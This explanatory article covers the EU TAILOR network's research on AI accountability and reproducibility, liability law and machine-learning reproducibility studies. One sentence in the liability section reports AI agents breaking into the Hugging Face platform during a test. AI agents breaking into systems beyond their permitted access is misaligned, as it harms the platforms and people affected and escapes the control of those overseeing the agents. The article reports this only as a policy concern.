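# Accountability and reproducibility in TAILOR's research on trustworthy AI

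## What did TAILOR ask about accountability and reproducibility?

TAILOR was a network of European research centres that worked on trustworthy AI, the European Union's term for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. The EU funded it from September 2020 to August 2024 through its Horizon 2020 research programme. The network divided trustworthiness into six dimensions, one of which was "accountability and reproducibility". Accountability concerns who has to answer when an AI system harms someone. A result is reproducible if a second team can get it again using the first team's data and setup.

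Accountability and reproducibility don't obviously belong together. The people who argue about accountability are mostly lawyers and philosophers, while reproducibility concerns people who run experiments. The EU's ethics guidelines, on which TAILOR built, treated them separately.

### The network and its two documents

The European Commission chose TAILOR under the call ICT-48-2020, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres", according to DFKI, a German AI research centre that took part. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinated the project, whose full title was "Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization". *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists 54 partners from 20 countries, plus around 100 other laboratories that chose to join the network.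 The project's CORDIS record lists 58 participants besides the coordinator, but five of the 58 are organisations legally linked to a partner, which leaves 54 partners including the coordinator. The project ended on 31 August 2024, according to *TAILOR*, the project record of VUB, a partner university in Brussels.

The partners produced more than 100 scientific articles in the first 18 months, but according to the report to the Commission, only "more than 14" had two or more partners behind them. That is few for a project meant to make scattered research groups work together, though the project was at an early stage and the pandemic had ruled out physical meetings.

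TAILOR organised its research in work packages. The third dealt with trustworthy AI itself, and TAILOR's early plan for it has six tasks, one for each dimension. Task 3.4 covers accountability and reproducibility. Most of what TAILOR wrote about this dimension is in two documents.

TAILOR's handbook is an online encyclopedia that network members wrote for students, researchers and non-experts. TAILOR planned one version for the project's 22nd month and another for its 46th. In CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council, one of the handbook's editors, said that the field lacked common ground "in both terms and definitions" and that the handbook was meant to supply a common language. Much of the handbook therefore summarises other people's research.

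The other is TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, which sets out research challenges for 2022–2030 and is meant to influence what the Commission funds. According to its draft, the editors first sent a questionnaire to the work package leaders but got too little back to build a roadmap from. They then ran workshops inside the scientific work packages and added material from three further workshops with industry and public bodies, on the public sector, mobility and healthcare.

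Linköping University presented the roadmap in October 2022. Törneholm (2022), in *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI*, described it as a first step towards standardisation. Törneholm also reported Heintz's complaint that legal specialists without expert knowledge of AI write many of the proposals for AI law. Heintz wanted researchers to supply that knowledge.

The draft left detailed priorities, actions and timing to a "second and final version". TAILOR's *Give us your feedback* invited only member organisations to comment on the first draft and promised other AI networks and the industry partnership a say in version 2. In December 2024, three months after the funding ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still described the published document as "the first version" and a living document. This is weak evidence that the second version never reached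 the public, because the notice reuses text from TAILOR's website that may have been out of date. The roadmap's wording on accountability discussed below comes from the draft of the first version.

### Where the EU's expert group had put these terms

TAILOR built on the work of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in June 2018 with 52 members from civil society, universities and industry. The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the seven requirements that an AI system should meet to be considered trustworthy.

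The next step was a checklist, the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Organisations tried out a first version in the second half of 2019, and the group presented the final one on 17 July 2020, after more than 350 stakeholders had taken part. Organisations pick the questions that suit their system and add others as they see fit, and no outside body checks the answers.

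The website for the checklist, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, breaks each of the seven requirements into smaller topics. The terms that TAILOR later gathered under one heading sit under three different ones:

| Term | Meaning | Requirement in the EU guidelines | Place in TAILOR's handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | An actor's obligation to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences | Accountability | Task 3.4 |
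| Auditability | The property of a system whose algorithms, data and design process internal or external auditors can assess | Accountability | Not among the keywords of task 3.4 |
| Traceability | The keeping of complete records of the data, processes, artefacts and people involved in an AI system's life cycle | Transparency | Task 3.4 |
| Reproducibility | The ability of independent researchers to get the same or reasonably similar results with the original data and experimental setup | Technical robustness and safety | Task 3.4 |

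TAILOR's members knew this layout. The handbook's own summary, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, places the terms exactly as the expert group did. The handbook's front page maps each requirement to a chapter and mentions "some differences in emphasis", such as covering privacy more than data governance. Its examples don't include the move of reproducibility and traceability to the accountability chapter, which is a bigger change.

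The meaning of "reproducibility" also changes, though less than its place. In the guidelines, an AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when somebody repeats it under the same conditions. The handbook's definition, used in the table, adds that the people who repeat the experiment must be independent of those who first ran it. If the manufacturer of a diagnostic system reruns its own tests, sees the same behaviour each time and keeps the data to itself, the tests could satisfy the guidelines' wording but not the handbook's, because no outside team can repeat them.

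The guidelines provide some support for TAILOR's grouping. The expert group accepted that people cannot always explain why a "black box" model, one whose inner workings they cannot follow, gave a particular output. For such cases, the group suggested other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. It therefore paired traceability with auditability, even though the two terms appear under separate requirements. It did not include reproducibility among these examples.

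### Why TAILOR joined them

In the TAILOR handbook entry *Accountability and Reproducibility*, Luciano Siebert links the two because both require logging. To hold anyone to account for an AI system, people must be able to observe and analyse the system and its outcomes, both before and after it goes into use. That requires records kept partly by software and partly by the organisation around it. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment needs the same kind of record. Logging for accountability therefore makes a team's work easier to reproduce, and reproducibility in turn gives reviewers something they can check. Siebert adds traceability as a third, closely related dimension.

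Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output. If the bank has kept the model version, the applicant's data and the settings, an auditor can rerun the application and check whether the result is the same. The auditor can also change one input, such as the postcode, and see whether the result changes. Without these records, the auditor has to rely on the bank's account of the decision.

But rerunning the system, however many times, shows the auditor only what it did, not whether the bank, the firm that sold the model or the employee who signed the letter is to blame. Siebert's claim is consistent with this limit, since the entry says only that reproducible systems "can" enable accountability. The entry supports the claim with an argument but no case or measurement. The argument also works better for records of a system in use than for the published experiments that the handbook's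 definition of reproducibility addresses.

TAILOR's *Reproducibility*, an entry by Riccardo Albertoni and three other researchers, links accountability and reproducibility differently. It points out that public bodies and companies pay for much of AI research, so researchers should have to show that their projects give reliable results. This makes scientists accountable to their funders, which is a sound reason to care about reproducibility but does little for the refused applicant. The entry also recommends software that records each stage of a model's development, from data collection to deployment, so that developers and auditors can inspect the choices made along the way. That is probably the best practical case for treating the two subjects together, since the same records serve both.

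TAILOR had not fully established a common language, though. The entry on reproducibility lists "replicability" and "repeatability" as synonyms, but a few paragraphs later it warns against confusing the three. The roadmap gives another definition, the ability "to consistently obtain commensurate results from an experimental setting", which doesn't specify whether a different team must make the second attempt.

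### What the roadmap asks for

Put as questions, the aims in TAILOR's roadmap for this dimension come to four:

- How can anyone attribute harm from an AI system to a human being or a group of human beings?
- Which legal answers already exist, both to that problem and to bias and unfairness in decisions that algorithms make?
- What do existing guidelines lack, and what could fill the holes?
- Which measures, quality standards and procedures would make learning methods, meaning programs that learn from data, reproducible?

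The question about harm is based on what the roadmap calls the "accountability gap". The draft defines this as "the capacity to attribute AI-related harm to a human or group of humans", although the gap must be the lack of that capacity. The slip is harmless, but the draft also gives no example of such a gap and doesn't explain how one arises.

TAILOR's legal question was what existing law offers a person who has suffered harm. The expert group's guidelines name lawfulness as one of the three components of trustworthy AI but don't examine it, assuming that existing law applies and that everyone must obey it. TAILOR also aimed to make every system that processes personal data accountable, and to give individuals rights they can use themselves, such as access to their data, the right to object and "private rights of action", which let a person sue without waiting for an authority. These are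 the tools of data protection law, which doesn't cover every case. A factory robot that injures a worker, for example, may process no personal data. The AI Act was still a proposal when the editors wrote.

The draft has only one sentence on guidelines. The editors wanted researchers to find the best available solutions or the missing parts and to "suggest new possibilities", but they did not name a guideline or a missing part. Their demand for all six dimensions is more useful. They wrote that industry needs methods to assess whether an existing system complies with the guidelines, to repair it if it doesn't, and to design a new one that does. The pages on accountability don't contain a test that a company could run on an existing system.

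The question about reproducibility has the clearest reasoning behind it. According to the roadmap, reproducibility matters because it gives people grounds to trust a method that "is not supported by a strong theory". Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will hold, but no such calculation exists for most of machine learning, so people come to trust a result when others obtain it too. Reproducing a result is hard when a model has many parameters, needs careful tuning to perform as intended, and depends on data that may be unavailable or peculiar. The draft distinguishes three levels of reproducibility but does not propose a standard for any of them.

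### Bias in the roadmap, control in the handbook

The roadmap also lists things to do about accountability, though oddly, most of them concern bias. It starts from a broad definition, in which accountability "regards the governance of the design, development, and deployment of algorithmic systems", but the next sentence begins "More specifically, bias mitigation includes". Researchers should acknowledge the systemic bias and discrimination that data and models may contain. They should formalise fairness objectives with help from law, the social sciences and the humanities, and build systems that do the least harm to historically disadvantaged communities and empower them. Only the last item goes beyond bias, calling for methods to validate and correct decisions and to let people take part in the design of systems.

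All of this is worth doing, but most of it would fit better in the roadmap's chapter on fairness, which covers many of the same topics. Conversely, the roadmap puts the auditing of AI systems under fairness, as a way to discover discrimination, although the expert group treated auditability as part of accountability. A company that followed the whole accountability list might end up with a much fairer system and still not know who is responsible when it fails.

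The handbook has a different focus. On its front page, TAILOR describes the "two souls" of the accountability chapter and connects accountability with "responsibility, blameworthiness, liability, and preventing misuse". Siebert's entry defines eight keywords, and none of the definitions mentions bias. One keyword is meaningful human control, the idea that an artificial system should not make morally consequential decisions without appropriate control by responsible humans. Another is the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to act on the relevant features of a situation without working through all the irrelevant ones. A third is "wicked problems", which science alone cannot properly resolve.

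These keywords relate to the roadmap's question about harm far more directly than the roadmap's own list does. If a machine can miss what matters in a situation and no responsible person controls it, the result can be harm that is hard to attribute to anyone.

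## Who answers when an AI system causes harm?

TAILOR's *Accountability*, a handbook entry by Luciano Siebert and Francesca Pratesi, describes a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. It lists five candidates for who should account for the harm, without choosing between them: the person in the car, the manufacturer, the programmer, the company that made the sensor and the person who tested the system.

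### Accountability as a relationship

The entry takes its definition from Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor that owes an explanation and a forum that judges it. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a professional body or the public.

Accountability in this sense concerns something that has happened, and it isn't the same as blame. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a child has to explain the damage, but few people would blame the driver if the explanation is good.

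The relationship has three phases. The actor informs the forum, the two discuss the account, and the forum can then impose consequences. A carmaker that publishes a long safety report but ignores every question about it has completed only the first phase.

In 2020 Maranke Wieringa reviewed the research on accountability for algorithms and sorted it under five points from Bovens's definition: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. TAILOR adopts this list, but its examples of a forum oddly include the EU's data protection regulation and the AI Act. These are rules, and they need a body such as a data protection authority to question a company or fine it.

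### The car and the pedestrian

TAILOR doesn't work its example through, but Wieringa's points make that fairly easy. Here is one way to fill them in:

| Candidate actor | What they would have to explain | Possible forum | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | Why they didn't brake or take over | Police, criminal court | Fine, loss of licence |
| Manufacturer | Why it sold a car that could miss a pedestrian on this road | Civil court, vehicle safety authority | Damages, recall |
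| Programmer | Which checks they left out, and why | Employer | Retraining, dismissal |
| Sensor maker | When the sensor fails, and whether it warned the carmaker | Carmaker, civil court | Damages, lost contract |
| Tester | Why no test covered this situation | Employer, vehicle safety authority | New test procedure, dismissal |

Consequences are most tangible where the forum has power over the actor, as a court does. Where an organisation regulates itself, they depend more on its sense of moral duty. This weakens accountability for the programmer and the tester, who answer mainly to an employer that may have its own reasons to protect or blame them. The manufacturer could show the court simulations and impact assessments from before the car went on sale, but these cannot cover everything the car might do.

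Suppose that the sensor works as specified but detects objects poorly at dusk. The programmer assumed that a camera would catch whatever the sensor missed, the tester followed a plan with no test at dusk, and the person in the car believed the advertisements. Each of them can reasonably explain their part in the accident that put the pedestrian in hospital. This is the "problem of many hands", in which it is reasonable to hold the group responsible for the outcome, but not any one of its members.

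*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2023) uses "many hands" more loosely, for cases where several people contribute to a decision and it becomes less clear who is responsible. It adds a "problem of many things", since sensors, processors and several AI programs also influence each other. The two uses of "many hands" call for different remedies. Good records can show who did what, but if everyone acted reasonably, they can't identify a culprit and the forum has to turn to the organisation.

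### Why some harms have no explanation

According to TAILOR's handbook, an accountability gap arises when people can neither predict nor control a learning system well enough to account for it. The handbook takes two kinds of gap from a 2021 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci.

A *public* accountability gap opens when citizens can't get an explanation for a decision by a public agency. If a benefits office turns down a claim because of a score, and no official can say what produced the score, the claimant can appeal but has no reasoning to challenge. A *moral* accountability gap opens when people lose the ability to make sense of an AI system's behaviour and explain it to each other. After the accident, the engineers may be unable to tell the pedestrian's family why the car didn't stop, or even to agree on the reason among themselves. This gap would remain even if the manufacturer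 paid damages.

Both gaps arise because nobody can account for something without some knowledge of it and some control over it. Understanding the algorithm doesn't always help, because its results may still be unpredictable.

The frame problem, which can make a machine miss what matters, explains part of this. Nobody at the carmaker decided that the car should ignore a person pushing a shopping trolley across the road at dusk. The case never came up, so nobody has a decision to justify. "Wicked problems", such as how much travel time a safer car is worth, also contribute. People disagree about the answer, and science can't settle it. A forum may therefore receive a full account of the car's cautiousness settings but have no agreed standard to judge it by.

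### Meaningful human control

If gaps come from a lack of knowledge and control, one response is to design systems that leave people enough of both. The idea of meaningful human control began in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that humans alone should control the use of lethal force and answer for it. Researchers later applied the idea to cars, drones and medical software, as Zgonnikov and Siebert explain in the TAILOR handbook entry *Meaningful human control*.

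Much of this work builds on a 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

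Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A car that slows down outside a school because the speed limit drops, but not for children playing in the street on a Sunday, is tracking the speed limit rather than the children's safety. Tracing requires a person who understood the system, not just a name in a log. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules doesn't meet this condition.

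Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. It isn't obvious whose reasons the car should track, since the passenger may be in a hurry while the pedestrian wants the car to slow down. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers at Delft University of Technology, tried to turn the conditions into practical guidance by proposing four design properties. Two of the group, Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov, also wrote the handbook entry.

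They apply the properties to an imaginary car that can complete a whole trip without help in normal conditions. The driver must stay alert and take over on request, but needn't keep their hands on the wheel. It doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy.

Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can operate. The group wants them also to define an explicit moral domain, which would specify where the system *ought* to operate, based on values such as safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. Designers might decide, for example, that a car shouldn't drive through a crowded street market even if it can. Software could enforce some of these limits, much as flight controls stop a pilot from pushing an aircraft beyond its safe limits. The group accepts that moral limits will stay imprecise,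 so people must decide when to depart from them.

The driver and the car need workable, compatible models of each other, the road and the task. The most dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Designers also have to decide whether the car should represent only a pedestrian's position and direction or also estimate the person's age and intentions.

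People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. The imaginary car meets these conditions poorly. Its driver has the legal authority to brake at any moment, but after half an hour of watching the car drive itself, they may have lost track of the traffic, and over the years they may also lose driving skill. If the alarm sounds a second before the collision, the driver is formally responsible for something they had no real chance to prevent, and the group calls a person in this position a "scapegoat".

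**Links between the car's actions and human decisions.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the car should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an accident, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it. If a manager had dropped the dusk tests to save time, a record of that decision would make it fairly clear who was responsible, even though many people were involved. The group therefore wants all relevant human decisions logged, including those about design and policy.

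The property about ability and authority is probably the most useful of the four, because it gives a reason to reject the idea that the person behind the wheel is always to blame. But the support for all four is thin. The group reached them by brainstorming and sorting ideas, and illustrated them with two invented scenarios, the car and a hiring system. The group considers each property necessary but says that all four together may not be sufficient, and leaves open how much of each a given system needs.

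### Objections to control as the answer

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that meaningful human control is "necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI", because it does not stop people from knowingly designing or using a system unethically. For example, a manufacturer could understand exactly how its car endangers pedestrians and sell it anyway. There would be no accountability gap in that case, since everyone would know whom to blame.

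Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues raised another objection in 2021, arguing that meaningful human control deals mainly with an operator and a weapon and neglects governance. Their alternative, Comprehensive Human Oversight, has three layers: the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern them. It is a framework for examining what control each layer provides before, during and after the use of an autonomous weapon.

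In Bovens's terms, the complaint is that the theory describes the actor but omits the forum. It seems largely fair as a criticism of the four properties. They would help investigators reconstruct the accident, but they don't determine who may demand the records, question the manufacturer or punish it.

In a preprint of *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, replied that later work had already dealt with some of these shortcomings, at least in part. His framework includes institutions and arranges the people who influence an autonomous system by their distance from it. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, manufacturers and those who train users, with government, regulators and society furthest out. Those further out exert influence through laws, training and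 software updates, and accidents can prompt public pressure for changes. Research on meaningful human control has also broadened to include institutions. The handbook that Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) present in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* covers law and governance as well as philosophy and engineering.

In the car example, an investigator using Calvert's scheme would look beyond the driver to the training course, the last software update and the authority that approved the vehicle. But the scheme is conceptual, and Calvert collected no data to test it. Calvert also concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because the relevant human reasons still have to be defined and validated for each system. In the paper's medical example, an oversight mechanism "must explicitly define" whether doctors, hospitals or system providers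 bear ultimate responsibility for a diagnosis, but the framework doesn't settle which of them should.

### What liability law offers the pedestrian

TAILOR also wanted to know how the law already answers this question. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to address fault and causation in claims for damage involving AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions.

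The proposal never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported. Poland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, had been interested in continuing the work, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and made it official on 6 October in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Calvert's paper, accepted in August 2025, still cites the proposal as a legislative effort in line with meaningful human control.

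That leaves the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It counts software as a product, and claimants don't have to show that anyone was at fault. The pedestrian has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused damage.

Proving a defect in a learning system is the hard part, and here the directive helps. If the pedestrian presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

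- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the pedestrian shows that a defect is likely.

Similar presumptions apply to causation, and the manufacturer may rebut any of them. A company that keeps no useful records may lack the evidence to do so.

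The directive also addresses the problem of many hands. If both the car and its sensor were defective, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the two companies divide the cost between them. The driver's inattention doesn't reduce the carmaker's liability, although the pedestrian's own carelessness may. The programmer and the tester are not liable under the directive because they are employees, and any claim against the driver depends on national law.

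One defence could reopen the accountability gap. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the car was under its control. Makers of unpredictable systems will surely try this argument. Member states can remove the defence, within limits.

The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a wording the EU corrected in May 2026. For a car sold earlier, the 1985 directive still applies, even if the accident happens years later. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and not all will meet the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, noted on 4 December that Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had no government bill in parliament. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*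 on the German news site ifun.de, told readers to expect the new rules for apps, software and AI systems on 9 December.

Many harms fall outside the directive. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. When a bank or benefits office wrongly turns someone down, that person has suffered none of these harms. The withdrawn proposal might have helped such people because it concerned fault rather than defective products.

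It is also doubtful whether the directive covers harm during testing, because it applies only once a product has reached the market or entered service. This became a political issue after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in the summer of 2026. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said several members of the European Parliament worried that the law didn't fully protect people or European businesses when large companies ran harmful experiments. The text of the directive supports their concern about businesses, since a company can't claim under it for its own losses.

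Parliament debated the matter on 22 October 2026. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Commission also defended its decision, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Kokalari's reply doesn't really answer the objection, because rules about how to build and supervise a system may prevent some accidents but don't by themselves compensate people hurt in the accidents that still happen.

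## Can another team reproduce a machine-learning result?

A court can order a carmaker to hand over its test results, but those results are hard to rely on if no other team can reproduce them. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in published papers. Albertoni, Colantonio and two colleagues reviewed this research in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), a survey that TAILOR partly funded. The four also wrote the handbook's entry on reproducibility.

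### Who repeats the work, with what, and why

The survey sorts the field's confused vocabulary by these three questions. Its recommended terms come out roughly like this:

| Term | Who repeats the work | With what | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The original team | Its own data and setup | To check that the result is stable |
| Reproducibility | An independent team | The original data and setup | To check the reported result |
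| Replicability | Usually an independent team | New data or a different setup | To see whether the conclusion still holds |
| Corroboration | Anyone | A new and different experiment | To gather new evidence for a hypothesis or theory |

Suppose a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A second team reproduces the result if it runs the original code on the original X-rays and gets the same accuracy. It replicates the result if it gets similar accuracy with X-rays from another hospital. Neither finding shows that the model relies on the lungs rather than on marks left by the scanner. Corroborating the hypothesis that it relies on the lungs requires a different experiment, such as covering them in the images and checking whether accuracy drops.

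Not everyone uses the words this way. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, doesn't separate reproducibility from replicability at all. For Gundersen, a computer scientist in Norway, a result is reproducible if independent investigators can reach the same conclusion by following the original team's documentation. He distinguishes four types by what that team shares:

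- **R1 Description:** text only.
- **R2 Code:** text and code.
- **R3 Data:** text and data.
- **R4 Experiment:** text, code and data.

An R4 experiment is the easiest to reproduce, but reproducing it gives the weakest evidence for the conclusion, because the result may depend on that particular code and data. If the second team also uses the same hardware, Gundersen writes, this means "only that someone else pushes a button". A team that reproduces the result from the text alone has much better grounds for believing the conclusion.

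He also asks how closely the two results agree. If the second team's model gives every X-ray the same label as the first team's did, the experiment is *outcome* reproducible. If some labels differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, it is *analysis* reproducible. If the analysis also differs but the conclusion is the same, it is *interpretation* reproducible.

### What happened when researchers checked

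Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, examined 400 papers from two leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2016. They checked whether the 325 papers that reported experiments documented 16 items, such as the training data, the source code and the hypothesis. On average, papers documented about a quarter of the items (between 20% and 30% at each conference), and none documented all 16.

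They concluded that most of the results were irreproducible, but they never tried to reproduce any. Their scoring was also strict, giving a paper no credit for a clearly explained goal unless the paper called it a goal.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, writing his own code without looking at the authors'. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

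Readability had the strongest relationship with successful reproduction. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement the method, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. Papers that specified their hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training) or contained more tables were also reproduced more often, while those with more equations per page were reproduced less often. Albertoni and colleagues report the finding about equations backwards. They also say that papers stating their computing resources were reproduced more often, but Raff found no significant relationship.

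Raff was much more likely to reproduce a paper when its authors replied to him. He wrote to the authors in 50 cases, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The replies may have supplied missing details, and may also have encouraged him to keep trying.

The figures of 24–26% and 63.5% are compatible because Gundersen and Kjensmo measured how well papers were documented, while Raff measured whether he could reproduce their results. A paper can omit its hypothesis and hardware and still contain everything a skilled programmer needs, or it can document most items but leave out one setting needed to reproduce the result. Raff's rate may be higher than the rate for the whole field, since he chose papers that interested him and many of the methods were already well known.

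Raff found no significant relationship between released code and successful reproduction. He deliberately didn't use the released code, so his finding suggests that authors who release code don't write noticeably more reproducible papers. He didn't test whether the code helps people who run it.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of highly cited papers. They selected 30, dropped eight that needed unavailable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers that shared code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone. Mismatches between the dataset in the paper and the one online were a major obstacle, but badly documented code was not.

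This is good evidence for sharing code, but the sample is tiny and the standard for success is generous. One of the six papers counted as successes had ten experiments, and the team completed one of them. Working code can also contain errors or differ from the method in the paper, so Raff's stricter test is still useful.

### What the survey recommends

Albertoni and colleagues combined checklists from conferences, companies and earlier research into recommendations on experiments, methods and data. They advise researchers to report the range of hyperparameters they tried, how they chose the final ones and how many times they trained the model. Researchers should also describe the hardware and software, and explain which data they excluded and how they divided the rest between training and testing.

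Some fields need additional measures. Hospitals often can't publish patient records, so one proposal in the survey would let a paper's reviewers examine the data in a private area. Robotics researchers should describe how they calibrated their equipment.

TAILOR's handbook also describes a simpler scale of three standards. For bronze, researchers publish the data, model and code. For silver, they also record the key details of the analysis, make every step deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and let others install the required software with one command. For gold, one command reproduces the whole analysis.

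The survey acknowledges that no study has established which features of a paper make it reproducible. Its list is a sensible collection of good practices, but nobody has shown how much each one helps.

### Why the same program gives different results

Even complete documentation may not be enough, because two training runs with the same code and data can produce different models. The variation enters in several ways:

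1. **Random initial weights.** A neural network starts with random values for its weights, the numbers that it adjusts during training. Different starting values can lead to different models.
2. **Data order.** The program usually shuffles the examples, and each one changes the weights that the next one meets.
3. **Parallel processing.** Several processes prepare data at once to save time. Whichever finishes first delivers its examples first, so the order can change even without deliberate shuffling.
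4. **Floating-point addition.** A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. With rounded numbers, the order affects the answer.

The last point is surprising, since in ordinary arithmetic the order of addition doesn't matter. But a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers has only about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000 it can store only every eighth whole number, so it rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers then give two answers:

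- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Real rounding errors are usually far smaller, but training repeats such sums a huge number of times, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Albertoni and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers in which GPU variation had a larger effect than the random choices in the training method.

There are remedies for each source, though none covers everything:

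| Remedy | What it controls | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices | Initial weights, shuffling and other random choices | Rounding on the GPU can still vary |
| Record-and-replay, which saves the random values from one run and reuses them in the next | Randomness in the software | Needs special tools and doesn't control the hardware |
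| Deterministic operations | The order of calculations | Often slower, and some operations have no deterministic version |
| Containers, which package a program with the software it needs | Software versions and settings | Ordinary containers don't remove differences between operating systems and hardware |

A stricter container called DetTrace made training with TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, reproducible without code changes, but made the training slower.

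Fixing the random seed can make a misleading result reproducible. If a method outperforms others with one seed but does worse than them with the next nine, anyone can reproduce the favorable result by using the first seed. The survey therefore also recommends that researchers report the average and the variation across runs.

### Language models and closed services

The 2023 survey deals mostly with training. Language models have since made variation during use a much bigger concern. These models write by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), people commonly assume a temperature of zero and a fixed seed are enough to make the output reproducible.

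A language model often gives different outputs when the same prompt is run again. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which affects rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that each calculation may be deterministic for a given batch, but the user can't control which other requests share it. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. Longer outputs therefore vary more, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) links to the greater inconsistency of reasoning models.

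Engineers can fix this. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab published software whose calculations don't depend on the batch, and got identical output in 1,000 runs of an open model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 61.5%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces determinism only for the requests that need it. That could suit a bank that has to reproduce its loan decisions but not its chatbot's conversations.

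Such software doesn't help if the model has changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind the same name. A researcher who repeats last year's prompts may then be testing a different model. If the provider withdraws the model and keeps its weights private, outsiders can't rerun the experiment. They may still be able to test the conclusion on another model, but that is replication rather than reproduction. Gundersen and colleagues add that, without the code and training data, outsiders also can't investigate what caused an effect.

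### AI agents that reproduce papers

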